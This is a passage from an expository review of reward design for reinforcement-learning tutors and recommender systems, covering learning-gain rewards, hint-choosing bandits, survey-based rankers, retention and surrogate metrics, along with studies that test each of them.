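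A linear algebra course has used a bonus very like this one. Bassen, Balaji and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, trained an agent to choose which of 12 short activities each learner should do, and when to stop and give the final test. The agent received 1 point for every activity it assigned. When the learner took the test, it received 1 point plus the learner's gain and lost 1.2 points per activity. For a complete course without discounting, the points for activities cancel and leave:

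total = 1 + gain − 0.2 × number of activities

The agent earns 2.2 when a learner improves on 2 test problems after 4 activities, and 0.6 when the same improvement takes 12 activities. The early points led the untrained agent to try longer and more varied courses, which protected the first learners from an agent that had learned only about the penalty.

The cancellation happens only if the learner reaches the test. If someone quit after eight activities, the agent would keep 8 points that are never subtracted, far more than it could get from a success. Bassen and colleagues define the total over complete courses, which avoids this, but a designer who used the same formula and also trained on unfinished courses would reward the agent for keeping people busy.

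### Trials with real learners

Bassen and colleagues tested their agent on Amazon employees who had signed up for the course. Of 1,987 people, 1,830 got the agent, 91 did all 12 activities in an order set by an instructional designer, and 66 chose their own path. Learners with the agent did fewer activities than either of the other groups. They gained more than those on the fixed course and about as much as those who chose their own path, and they dropped out at a lower rate than the latter. Over the trial, the average number of activities fell from about ten to about four with no loss of learning.

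This is a good result for a reward built on learning gain, but the control groups were small. The final test also used the same six problems as the first one and came at the end of a course designed to take at most 90 minutes. Four activities may well be enough to pass a test right after the course, but nobody checked whether they were enough a month later, when the other eight might have helped.

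A maths tutor for children used a similar reward with some engagement mixed in. Ruan, Nie and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task*, taught volume through a story in which a friendly monster could give a hint, ask a guiding question, encourage the child or simply smile. The agent behind the monster learned from:

reward = gain − 0.013 × hints + 0.1 × "helpful" clicks − 8 if the child quits

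The test had eight questions, so the penalty for losing a child equalled the largest possible gain, and ten clicks on the "helpful" button earned as much reward as one more correct answer. This gave the agent two incentives to please children besides teaching them. The quitting penalty seems easy to defend, but rewarding clicks seems harder to justify because learners judge their own progress poorly. At this weight, the clicks probably did little harm.

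In the main study, the 258 children with the monster improved by 0.84 points on average and the 68 in the control group by 0.44, a difference that could be due to chance. A follow-up with 35 children had the same outcome. The title refers to the children who started with 0 to 2 points out of 8. With the monster, they gained about 2 points in both studies, which at least doubled their scores. But only seven such children had the monster in the follow-up, and the one significant comparison with the control group was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The control version also had no story and no helper, so even a reliable difference would not show that the agent's learning caused it. These results are weak evidence for the plausible idea that adaptive help matters most for struggling children.

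The clearest null result comes from a five-week study of 56 children at a German primary school, reported in *Real-World Testing Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Education* (Riedmann, D'Eramo and Lugrin, 2025). The children used a reading app in which a cartoon owl responds to mistakes. In the standard version, experts had fixed the order of the owl's responses. In the other, an agent chose between a comment, a hint and the solution. The agent earned up to 1 point if the child's next answer was right, scaled down for earlier mistakes in that game. The researchers randomly assigned each child to one of the two versions.

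The agent's average total reward was 42% higher than it had been in training on old data. The children's reading rose from the 38th to the 53rd percentile with the agent, about as much as with the standard app, where it rose from the 34th to the 51st. Motivation fell in both groups. The higher reward therefore brought no detectable benefit on the reading test. The agent was still learning at the end, and there may have been little for it to improve because it controlled only the type of feedback in an app that already worked. Even so, the result suggests that a rising reward is not reliable evidence of learning.

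The older trials look more encouraging than these three. Riedmann and colleagues cite a review in which 21 of 36 studies found that at least one trained policy beat every alternative it faced, often by a large margin. However, 71% of the successful studies had compared their agents only with random choices or with other trained policies that had no record of working well. Beating a random order shows that order matters, but not that a school should replace its teacher's order with the agent's.

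Success also varied by type of task. Agents that scheduled flashcards succeeded in 11 of 14 studies, helped by decades of psychological research on forgetting and spacing. Agents that had to order topics that build on one another, as in a school maths curriculum, did not clearly succeed in any study. Agents also tended to do better when the material was new to learners, who then had more to gain and had not already learned much of it elsewhere. Most of these conditions favour a vocabulary app over a general school tutor.

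### Choosing hints for a million students

The largest test of a learning-based reward took place on the website of the CK-12 Foundation, an American non-profit that offers free school courses. Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, studied what the site should do when a student gets a science question wrong. The site can show a hint, a paragraph from the lesson or definitions of key words. It can also remove one wrong option, reveal the first letter of the answer, or offer no help. The student then tries again, and a session is complete after ten correct responses.

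The designers wanted to promote knowledge and engagement, neither of which they could observe. They settled on a weighted sum of two things they could:

reward = 0.4 × retry correct + 0.6 × ability

"Retry correct" is 1 if the student gets the same question right on the second attempt. "Ability" is a score for the whole session, based on the student's first attempts at every question and adjusted for difficulty. "Retry correct" was meant to keep students going by getting them past the current question, and "ability" was meant to favour help that would also be useful on later questions. To set the weights, the researchers tried every split from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and experts chose the one that improved both measures substantially.

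For several months in 2022 and 2023, the site chose its help at random, about 23.8 million times for about one million students. The researchers then trained a separate bandit for each of 10,210 questions, choosing among 43,355 pieces of help.

One biology question about proteins in cell membranes shows what the data looked like. Between 870 and 990 students saw each option.

| Help shown | Retry correct | Ability | Reward |
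|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | −0.17 | 0.03 |
| Hint: "mono-" means single | 69% | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Hint: meaning of "integral" | 26% | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Paragraph from the lesson | 77% | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Definitions of key words | 26% | −0.23 | −0.03 |

The paragraph helped students most on the retry, perhaps because it nearly states the answer. The hint about "mono-" helped slightly less on the retry but was associated with higher scores over the whole session, possibly because students can use a prefix again elsewhere. A site that rewarded only the next answer would therefore show the paragraph, while one that used the combined reward would show the hint. Two of the options, both written by experts, did worse than offering no help.

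In 2023, the researchers compared the trained bandits with random help in about 166,000 live sessions. Each table cell shows the result with random help first, then with the bandits.

| Course | Retry correct | Ability | Sessions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 58.5% → 68.3% | 0.87 → 1.01 | 67.6% → 71.2% |
| Life science | 55.9% → 64.2% | 0.93 → 1.13 | 60.8% → 65.1% |
| Physical science | 55.2% → 62.6% | 0.71 → 0.76 | 50.9% → 53.5% |
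| Earth science | 59.3% → 65.8% | 0.57 → 0.72 | 44.1% → 47.6% |
| Chemistry | 54.7% → 59.2% | 0.99 → 1.08 | 58.1% → 60.4% |
| Physics | 52.8% → 56.8% | 1.14 → 1.20 | 47.5% → 48.6% |

Every measure rose, although the gains in ability in physics and physical science are small enough to be due to chance. Students succeeded more often and were more likely to finish, so rewarding learning did not reduce engagement on the site here. The comparison was again with random help, which included options known to be useless. A fairer test of what the training added is to compare the bandits with a rule that always shows the paragraph. In an analysis of the earlier data, 67.3% of retries were correct with the bandits and 61.5% with that rule.

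All of these measures come from the same session as the help, and the trial had no delayed test. It therefore shows that students performed better during practice, including on questions they had not yet seen when they got the help, but it is not evidence of lasting learning.

### Why the quicker measure was often the better target

For the average question, Schmucker and colleagues found that bandits trained on the retry did better on every measure, including ability, than those trained on ability, even though the protein question suggests that a designer who cares about the whole session should train on ability. The retry worked better because ability scores are noisier. A student's ability score depends on everything that happens in a session, most of which has nothing to do with one hint, whereas the retry comes seconds after the hint.

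For biology, the researchers report the average gap between the best and worst help for a question, and the variance of each measure, which describes how widely individual students differ. The number of students needed to detect a gap is proportional to variance/gap²:

| Measure | Gap | Variance | Variance/gap² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry correct | 0.230 | 0.221 | 4.2 |
| Ability | 0.302 | 3.621 | 39.7 |
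| Session completed | 0.042 | 0.084 | 47.6 |

By this calculation, ability needs more than nine times as many students as the retry. The true ratio is probably higher, because noise alone will create a gap between the best-looking and worst-looking options.

This can favour the less relevant measure. Suppose that one hint is better than another by 0.1 in ability and by 8 percentage points on the retry, and that 500 students see each. With the variances above, the better hint will come out ahead about 80% of the time on ability and more than 99% of the time on the retry. Suppose also that the best hint differs between the two measures for 15% of questions. A bandit trained on the retry then picks the better hint for ability about 85% of the time, compared with 80% for a bandit trained on ability itself. With ten times as many students, the bandit trained on ability does better.

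Schmucker and colleagues built this trade-off into their training. For each question, the program finds the help with the best combined reward and the help with the best retry rate. It uses the help with the best retry rate unless a statistical test shows that the other's combined reward is significantly higher.

The choice of reward mattered most on the 178 biology questions, out of 1,336 analysed, for which the researchers could detect differences in ability between the kinds of help. There, bandits trained on the retry alone reached 67.2% correct retries and an ability of 0.25, while those trained on the combined reward reached 63.7% and 0.33. Over all 1,336 questions, the results were almost indistinguishable.

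Success on the retry worked as a proxy for learning partly because experts had written the help and no option simply displayed the answer. If one had, nearly every retry would have been correct, the bandits would have chosen that option for almost every question, and the site would have had much the same problem as the plain chatbot in the Turkish classrooms.

Schmucker and colleagues also tried to tailor the help to each student, using 20 details such as current ability and speed. Of roughly 7,500 pieces of help, they found a significant benefit from personalising the choice for three when measured by the retry and one when measured by ability. Most of these questions test recall of facts, so one good explanation may suit nearly everyone. Improving the hints would probably help students on this site more than improving the agent that chooses them.

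### The chance of staying as a discount

None of these rewards handles the learner who leaves in a principled way. A fixed penalty for quitting needs a number that somebody has to make up, and a bonus for staying pays the agent for time in which nobody learns anything. Zhai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education*, propose a neater solution for a vocabulary app, in a system they call AI-Tutor. Its reward for showing a word is:

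reward = (1 − p) + β × (half-life after − half-life before)

Here p is the estimated chance that the learner can already recall the word, and β sets the weight on lasting memory. The first part is the opposite of a reward for correct answers, because it is largest for the words the learner is least likely to recall. In the memory example, the first quick review would earn 0.03 + 0.2β and the first spaced review 0.5 + 2β, so AI-Tutor's reward is higher for the spaced one at any positive β.

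Used alone, this reward would bury learners in hard, unfamiliar words. AI-Tutor restrains it by replacing the fixed discount factor with s, the estimated chance that the learner carries on after this word:

value = reward + s × (expected value from the next word onwards)

Suppose a tutor earns 1 point for each hard word and the learner has an 80% chance of staying after each one, while an easier mix earns 0.6 points per word with a 90% chance of staying. The expected totals are 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 points for hard words and 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 points for the easier mix, so the tutor should choose the easier mix. If that mix kept only 85% of learners at each step, its expected total would fall to 4 points, and the tutor should choose hard words.

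Engagement therefore counts only when it leads to learning. A game that taught nothing would be worth 0/(1 − 0.99) = 0, even if almost nobody left it. Playing it for a minute could still be worthwhile if that kept someone for the lesson that followed. Of the designs in this section, this one deals most directly with the conflict between keeping learners and teaching them.

The half-life part of the reward is still a proxy that a designer should monitor. Doubling a half-life from 16 to 32 days adds 16β to the reward and raises recall after 30 days by 25 percentage points. Doubling it from 256 to 512 days adds 256β, sixteen times as much, but raises recall by only about 4 points. An agent maximising this reward could neglect weak words to review ones the learner already knows, unless each further review of a strong word adds much less to its half-life.

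In the reported results, AI-Tutor kept 31.1% of learners to the end of a 28-day course, compared with 11.2% for the best rival method, and the average score on a final exam on 1,000 words was 55.9% against 22.4%. Of the cut-down versions, the one with a fixed discount factor of 0.99 performed worst. A policy that always chose the word the learner was least likely to know drove nearly everyone away by about day 20.

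Only simulated learners took that course and exam. The paper's abstract describes an evaluation on 23 million learning records from 33,700 learners, but Zhai and colleagues used those records, from the Chinese vocabulary app MaiMemo, to build two simulators. They trained AI-Tutor on one, fitted to half of the learners, and tested it on 1,000 simulated learners from the other, fitted to a separate 40%. The model's estimate of s determines when a simulated learner leaves, and its estimate of memory determines how the learner answers exam questions.

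The records came from learners who had received words at random, so the simulators could pick up the effect of the words and not only the habits of people who chose them. Using different learners for training and testing also guards against an agent that has merely memorised quirks in one set of records, but not against an error that both simulators share. Both use the same model of forgetting, the agent is rewarded for longer half-lives in that model, and the exam score is computed from those half-lives. MaiMemo also asks learners whether they can recall a word and records their reply, so any overconfidence carries over into both simulators. A live trial with a supervised test some weeks later would resolve most of these doubts, and the simulated effect is large enough to make one well worth running.

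### Chatbots and simulated students

A language model that conducts a whole lesson can do far more than an agent that picks from a menu of hints, but training it by reinforcement learning takes many conversations. The cheapest way to generate them is to have other language models play the students. The obvious reward is the simulated student's improvement after the conversation, but if the tutor states the answer, a simulated student that can still see the conversation will copy it and score full marks. Testing the student on a new problem, with the conversation hidden, makes copying harder. Penalising the tutor for giving answers away also helps, though someone has to define what counts. Neither remedy makes the simulated student forget things, get bored or misunderstand in the way a twelve-year-old does.

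*Access Timing as Scaffolding* (Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo, 2026) rewarded an agent for deciding when students could use a chatbot, rather than training the chatbot itself. University students read three short texts about social media and self-image and answered questions on them, and the agent could unlock an ordinary language model at any point in each task. Its reward had five parts: points for finishing, a penalty for time taken, and three terms from theories of learning, which favoured access after a struggle, penalised access too early and encouraged a mix of tasks with and without AI. None of these measures what a student learned, so the reward relied on the theories being right, which the experiment tested on real people.

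After a drawing exercise to clear their short-term memory, 105 students took a test without AI. The table gives average scores out of 8.

| Access to AI during the tasks | Test score |
|---|---|
| Always | 4.03 |
| When the agent allowed it | 5.11 |
| Never | 5.25 |

The agent's students did significantly better than those with unlimited access, but no better than those with no access. They were also more accurate than students with unlimited access at judging which of their own answers were right. Rotter and colleagues suggest that timed access may have advantages over a ban because the agent's students made fewer mistakes during the tasks, but that difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the uneven mix of men and women in the groups.

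Since 43% of the agent's students never used the AI, much of the benefit may have come from using it less. The researchers also gave everyone in a session the same kind of access, and with only nine sessions, an unusually alert or tired group could have shifted the averages. On this evidence, the agent removed most of the harm of unlimited access, but its students did no better than those who read the text unaided.

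Rotter and colleagues trained the agent entirely on simulated students, with settings based on a pilot of nine people. The simulated students answered wrongly when they didn't know something or made a slip. One real participant worked out that a few wrong answers would unlock the AI and reported being tempted to give them on purpose.

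## Recommenders rewarded for satisfaction, return visits and other long-run measures

Designers of a tutoring agent can usually test learners, but a video feed has no equivalent test, so designers who want to serve people better than clicks allow need other evidence of what users value. They have rewarded recommenders for satisfaction reported by some users, satisfaction inferred from everything users do, return visits, and early behaviour that tends to precede a good outcome. All four rewards are still proxies, and they fail in different ways.

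### Surveys that few people answer

To build a survey-based ranker, a platform asks a random sample of users a question, such as whether a post was worth their time. It trains a model to predict the answers from details of the post, the user and the user's reactions. The model then predicts an answer for every post the ranker is considering, and the ranking formula includes that prediction with its own weight. YouTube's valued watch time relies on such predictions. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop held by Cunningham and colleagues already used such surveys. A random sample represents users more evenly than clicks and reactions do, since most of those come from a small minority of users.

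Predictions of people's survey answers are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both follow bell curves, a model that weak puts two randomly chosen posts in the right order only 56% of the time. The model is more useful when a ranker chooses from many posts. The post with the highest prediction out of 100 would score about half a standard deviation above average in the survey, assuming the model's errors are random. But several platforms said that the same model performed differently on different subjects, such as cats and politics. A ranker that always picks the highest prediction will favour whichever subject the model overrates.

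The wording of survey questions also affects the answers. Workshop participants had often found that people answer differently when asked whether they like a post than when asked whether it is good for the world. People rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale, so YouTube once offered five options that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with only one negative. Some platforms have tried different wordings until the answers matched quality scores they already used. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers tracked other measures of misinformation. A company that picks its question this way appears to have its users' backing for a decision it has already made.

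Even so, the answers can improve a feed. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though others did not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this.

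### A questionnaire system in a live test

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent design called EASQ. Most of the team work at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. On about 0.5% of video views, a small panel under the video shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?", and the user can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". Users respond to fewer than 2% of these panels, which gives less than one answer per 10,000 views.

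If a ranker trained on these answers and on watch time together, the watch data would outweigh the answers. EASQ therefore uses two networks. The main network, which alone chooses what people see, learns to rank videos from behaviour, while a small network learns only from pairs of videos that users rated differently. Training then adjusts the main network to rank the satisfying video in each pair further ahead of the other, and adjusts it more when that video's lead is smaller than the lead the small network gives it.

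The team tested EASQ for seven days on 5.1% of the platform's main traffic, in two settings. The table shows changes relative to the existing ranker.

| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Time in the app | +0.40% | +0.34% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention | +0.04% | +0.04% |

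Li and colleagues interpret the extra time in the app as evidence of sustained user value. A week of longer visits can't establish that, because in the two-selves model visits also get longer when people lose control of how long they stay. The questionnaire results are better evidence, and both improved. But they measure satisfaction with individual videos, and someone could be satisfied with each of fifty videos and still wish they had stopped at ten.

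The answers may also be unrepresentative. The panel appears only after a user has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. This avoids snap judgements, but it excludes people who abandon a misleading video before then. To validate the questionnaire, the team showed that people watched and reacted more than usual when they called a video satisfying, and less than usual when they didn't. Some agreement between answers and behaviour is reassuring, but the questionnaire would be redundant if they always agreed.

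Platforms can partly correct for differences in who answers surveys. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that weights answers by how likely each person was to respond, so that if sports fans answer twice as often as everyone else, each fan's answer counts half as much. This works only for differences the platform can observe. A platform can also make answering easier, but that may not be enough. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building A News Recommender* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) reports very low response to the short weekly surveys in the team's own newsletter, POPROX. The team still considers surveys essential, because many readers only skim the headlines, and a click-based system gets no sign of satisfaction from a reader who never clicks.

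### Buttons, settings and quality scores

Users can also state their preferences through buttons and settings. Most platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that only a few per cent of users use controls other than following accounts. Far more people use a setting when it is the default. According to a Meta document quoted in a court case, 0.72% of people chose to hide like counts when they had to opt in, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. One platform increased use of its controls as much as tenfold by making them more visible or prompting people to use them.

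Rare signals can still be informative. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones, but it trained a model to predict dislikes from small signals such as closing a post, and used the model in ranking. Users' "worth your time" answers improved by 3.3%, and the prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%. The main danger of using negative feedback is that some people report or block content to hurt an opponent, so platforms limit how much these signals count or give less weight to users who abuse them.

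Quality scores need no action from the user. Paid raters or a classifier score each post, and the score is the same for every user. Many workshop participants had found that quality and predicted engagement were negatively related, particularly for political and health content and for posts that spread through long chains of shares. They generally believed that giving quality some weight increases long-term retention. Quality scores are easier to collect than survey answers, but they depend on the platform's definition of quality, which users may not share.

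### Inferring value from a button

Milli and colleagues' hidden-value model uses one of these rare signals to interpret all the common ones. Suppose that Twitter users press "See less often" on 1% of tweets, and never on a tweet they value. Milli and colleagues start with a guess that users value 50% of tweets. All the presses then fall on the other half, so users press the button on 2% of the tweets they don't value.

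This makes it possible to work out how many of the tweets people act on in other ways are ones they don't value. If people press the button on 0.6% of the tweets they reply to, then they don't value 0.6/2, or 30%, of those tweets. The table shows the same calculation for two other actions, again with invented press rates.

| Action | Press rate after the action | Share of tweets valued |
|---|---|---|
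| Click | 0.9% | 55% |
| Reply | 0.6% | 70% |
| Retweet | 0.1% | 95% |

A different starting guess would change the percentages but not their order. The full model also learns what combinations of actions mean, which a weighted sum can't do. For example, a reply might be good evidence of value only when it comes with a like.

The arithmetic above works only if nothing but value affects whether someone presses the button. The full model relaxes this and makes three assumptions instead:

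- The button carries information about value, whatever else the user has done.
- No other action depends on the press, which is reasonable if pressing is the last thing a user does with a tweet.
- Once someone has pressed the button, the actions that led up to it reveal nothing more about value.

It also has to estimate how those earlier actions relate to value. Milli and colleagues do this by comparing tweets that Twitter recommended at random with tweets its algorithm chose, and assuming that people valued the chosen ones more often. They warn that the estimate is rough. If the algorithm was trained to get clicks, its choices will attract extra clicks for reasons other than value, and the model will overestimate how strongly clicks indicate value. Some of the error in the old reward can therefore carry over into the new one.

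A larger problem is that the model treats silence as mild approval. People who enjoy a quarrel, or who can't stop watching, have little reason to press "See less often". The hidden-value approach therefore probably works best on removing content that people recognise as unwanted, and much less well on content they want in the moment but regret later.

### Rewarding people's return

A return visit seems to be better evidence of value than a click, because the user has had time to think. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, 2023) describes an agent at Kuaishou trained to minimise the total time between a user's sessions. If someone closes the app at 9 p.m. and opens it at 7 a.m., the gap is ten hours, and the agent does better if its choices shorten later gaps. Training is difficult because a session may contain a hundred videos but lead to only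 one return, with no record of which video prompted it. Cai reports that the system significantly improved retention in live experiments and that Kuaishou has fully launched it.

On Pinterest, where people save images and links to look at later, it can be hard to tell what brought someone back to a saved item. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) notes that the return may come days or weeks after the save, and that a notification, a change in the interface or a new plan could have prompted it. The company's system links these visits to earlier activity and ranks items higher if they are likely to bring people back.

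Spotify has a podcast recommender that it rewards for listening over months. Suppose 10% of listeners start show A when they see it, and then play it on 2 days over the next two months. Only 6% start show B, but they play it on 9 days. A recommender that counts starts will choose A, while one that counts later listening will choose B, because B averages 0.54 days of listening per recommendation and A averages 0.20. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) reports that Spotify's system serves hundreds of millions of listeners and had better long-term results in randomised tests.

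Engagement and retention often rise and fall together. Several platforms have kept some users on largely chronological feeds for months or years, and Cunningham and colleagues report that those users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to keep coming back. Twitter's chronological group saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. Ranking by predicted engagement therefore seems to make people more likely to return than no ranking does, although the ranked feeds also used quality scores and other terms.

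One objection to rewarding return visits is that people also return out of habit. Someone who checks an app for two minutes every hour produces much shorter gaps than someone who spends a satisfying hour there each evening, so Kuaishou's reward would favour the first pattern. Habitual checking was among the regrets of the Android users Cho and colleagues interviewed. American students' answers about TikTok also suggest that people keep returning to a platform because their friends are there, even when they would rather nobody used it.

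### Inferring value from the timing of visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, offer a reply to this objection. They keep the two selves of Kleinberg and colleagues' model and assume that impulsive and useful sessions bring people back at different speeds. A moreish session creates an urge to return that soon fades, while a useful one has a weaker but longer-lasting effect. The model gives the rate at which a user opens the app as:

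rate = μ + sum over past sessions of (α₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂t))

Here μ is the user's baseline rate and t is the time since each session. The impulsive and useful effects of a session have sizes α₁ and α₂, and fade at speeds β₁ and β₂. This is a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily makes another more likely. Statisticians also use such models for earthquakes.

The simulations use β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1. Suppose that a moreish session has α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.1, and a useful one has α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.4. With time measured in days, each session adds the following to the rate at which the user returns.

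| Days since the session | After a moreish session | After a useful session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Each session directly causes an average of half an extra visit, so counting visits doesn't distinguish the sessions, but the timing of those visits does. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, given enough data, their method recovers a user's impulsive and useful tastes separately, so the recommender can rank items by the useful ones alone. The proof requires that the effects of the two tastes on return visits fade at different speeds, that the user sees a wide enough variety of content, and that what the feed shows doesn't depend on when the user has previously visited. The last condition looks hard to meet, because a real feed updates after every visit.

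The researchers tested the method only on simulated users who behaved as the model assumes. In these tests, it found the most useful items. Optimising for both tastes together gave users only about half as much utility when the two were even slightly opposed. One test used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each for a single user, which would take someone who opened an app ten times a day about 280 years to produce. A platform could pool data from similar people, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest, but this would treat them as one person.

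The method also depends on impulses fading quickly. When the researchers made both effects fade at the same speed, the errors in the estimated tastes became very large. They say they don't model long-term addictive behaviour. In Allcott and colleagues' trial of time limits, the effects of earlier use lasted for weeks, so the model might count a habit as lasting value. The method therefore works against the urge to reopen an app five minutes after closing it, but not against a routine built up over a year.

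### Comparing whole histories

Another design avoids writing down a reward for each recommendation. In *PrefRec*, a "teacher" compares two records of a user's behaviour over time and says which is better. A program then learns a reward for each step that would explain the teacher's choices:

probability of preferring history 1 = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

In *PrefRec*, Xue, Sun and colleagues (2023) learn rewards from a teacher's preferences between pairs of user histories. If the total rewards over two histories are 3 and 1, the teacher should prefer the first 88% of the time. Training adjusts the step-by-step rewards until these probabilities match the teacher's answers, and an agent then learns to recommend items that earn those rewards. They report that this method beat earlier ones on three tasks they designed to measure long-term engagement.

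PrefRec learns from what it calls "human preferences", but these come from a teacher, which can be a crowd worker or a program, rather than from the person using the feed. The teacher compares users' histories and prefers those in which someone becomes more active. If one user goes from two visits a day to nine and another goes from nine to two, the teacher picks the first and takes the rise as a sign of satisfaction, although the second may be visiting less for an unrelated reason, such as a new job. PrefRec solves the technical problem of turning a judgement about several weeks into a reward for each recommendation, but its goal is still engagement.

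A platform could use the same method with a better training signal by showing people summaries of two of their own weeks and asking which they would rather repeat. Their answers would supply the reflective judgement that a rating of one video misses, though people remember ordinary weeks poorly and few would respond.

### Predicting the outcome from early signs

If the goal is for people to be active in six months, waiting for the result makes learning extremely slow. A surrogate is an early measurement that predicts the later outcome, and a surrogate index combines several of them:

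index = E[Y | S, X]

Y is the later outcome, S the early measures and X what the platform knew about the user beforehand. The formula gives the average later outcome among people with the same early behaviour and background. The platform estimates this average from older data, where it already knows the outcomes, and uses it to score a new change after a week.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) describes two assumptions that must hold in addition to random assignment in the short test. The first, surrogacy, is that once the early measures are known, knowing which version of the feed a user had does not change the predicted outcome, so the change must affect the outcome only through those measures. The second, comparability, is that the early measures have the same relation to the outcome in the old data and the new test.

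Clickbait can violate the first assumption. Suppose that in a firm's old data, the share of people still active after six months is 40% plus one percentage point for each click in their first week. In that data, people left about four of the items they clicked on almost immediately, regardless of how many they clicked on in total. The firm then tests a feed with more clickbait.

| | Ordinary feed | Clickbait feed |
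|---|---|---|
| Clicks in the first week | 20 | 25 |
| Clicks abandoned at once | 4 | 12 |
| Predicted share active after six months | 60% | 65% |
| Actual share active after six months | 60% | 57% |

Each abandoned click makes people trust the feed less and lowers the true share by one point. The index counts only clicks, so it predicts a gain of five points when the true share falls by three. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Adding abandoned clicks to the early measures solves the problem here, because 44% plus one point per click minus one point per abandoned click gives the true share for both feeds, but in practice the firm has to know which measures to add.

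Surrogacy can also fail when the early measures capture every effect of the change. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that something unrecorded may affect both early and later behaviour. People with a lot of free time click more and stay longer. If free time accounts for half the relation in the example, five extra satisfying clicks will raise the share of active users by 2.5 points instead of 5. The second assumption could fail as creators adapt, because an extra click predicts less once more headlines are misleading.

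### Surrogates in use

Google has used surrogates as a reward on a platform with billions of users. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022) first studied 2 million people who visited rarely. Only 2.3% had become frequent visitors after five months, and in a longer study the change took a median of 14 weeks. An agent can learn very little from a reward that arrives so late and for so few people.

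The researchers looked for earlier behaviour that predicted which of these people would visit more. They tested behaviours such as finishing a large part of each item, returning to the same topics, consuming the same item again, and watching or reading about a wide range of subjects. The last of these was among the behaviours that predicted more frequent visits. They then added the best predictors to the reward of a reinforcement-learning recommender, and several live experiments showed an improvement in long-term user experience, which the paper defines as people visiting the platform more often.

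The live experiments matter more than the study of old records because people who are becoming keen on a platform may explore more subjects as a result. If so, pushing variety on everyone would achieve nothing. A crude measure of diversity is also easy to inflate. One in the paper divides the number of topics by the number of items, so an agent could get a perfect score by never showing two videos on the same subject.

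A study of newspaper discounts, *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), compared a surrogate index with actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the index gave estimates of the discounts' effect indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. A policy that chose discounts to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy. Some changes are permanent and keep affecting people after the early measures are taken. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* adapts surrogates to that case and reports better predictions than existing methods in two experiments on the Chinese social network WeChat, each with more than a million users.

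*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) cites a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora that varied the number of advertisements. When researchers compared the experiment's results with predictions from ordinary usage data, they found that a wide range of statistical methods gave biased answers, sometimes with the wrong sign.

### Whether a week is long enough

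Sigerson and colleagues gathered the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities on how to predict long-run effects from short tests. Most thought that effects rarely change sign over time. In a review of 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision would have been the same after two weeks as after two months in 95% of cases. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it had found no experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. The experts also suspected that reversals get too much attention because they make better stories.

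This is a serious argument against dismissing all short tests, but it applies least to the rewards discussed here. The experts said reversals are more common with pricing, aggressive charging in games and changes to content quality. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos and Facebook's removal of quality terms are both changes to content quality. So is a Facebook change that sent people only relevant notifications, after which they spent less time on the service at first but more than the comparison group after a year. A 5% error rate also matters for a large platform, because at 10,000 tests a year, 500 decisions would be different.

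Effects on retention are especially slow to appear. On social media, the experts estimate that a ranking change takes about a month to reach half its eventual effect on daily users. If the remaining effect halves each month, the change reaches 15% of its full effect after a week, 28% after two weeks and 98% after six months. The seven-day trial of EASQ is therefore weak evidence about retention, and its gain of 0.04% could grow several times larger or turn out to be temporary. Gains can also shrink as a novelty wears off. When Pinterest added notification badges, daily users rose by 7%, but the gain later fell to 2.5%.

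According to the experts, it is often hard to do better than the short-run version of the outcome itself, such as visits in the first week as a guide to visits in six months. They preferred simple surrogates to elaborate ones, partly because colleagues stop trusting a number when nobody can explain why it moved. They also preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments rather than from ordinary usage, because random assignment removes the influence of factors such as users' free time. But few platforms have run enough long experiments to do this, and Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

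### More use as the measure of success

Most of these systems are still judged by how much people use them. The main results reported for EASQ are about time in the app, while Kuaishou's retention agent is judged by the number of daily users and Google's surrogates by how often people visit. A long-run measure of use corrects a horizon that is too short, but it doesn't resolve a conflict of interest between a firm and its users, because a firm that sells attention also wants people to keep coming back for years.

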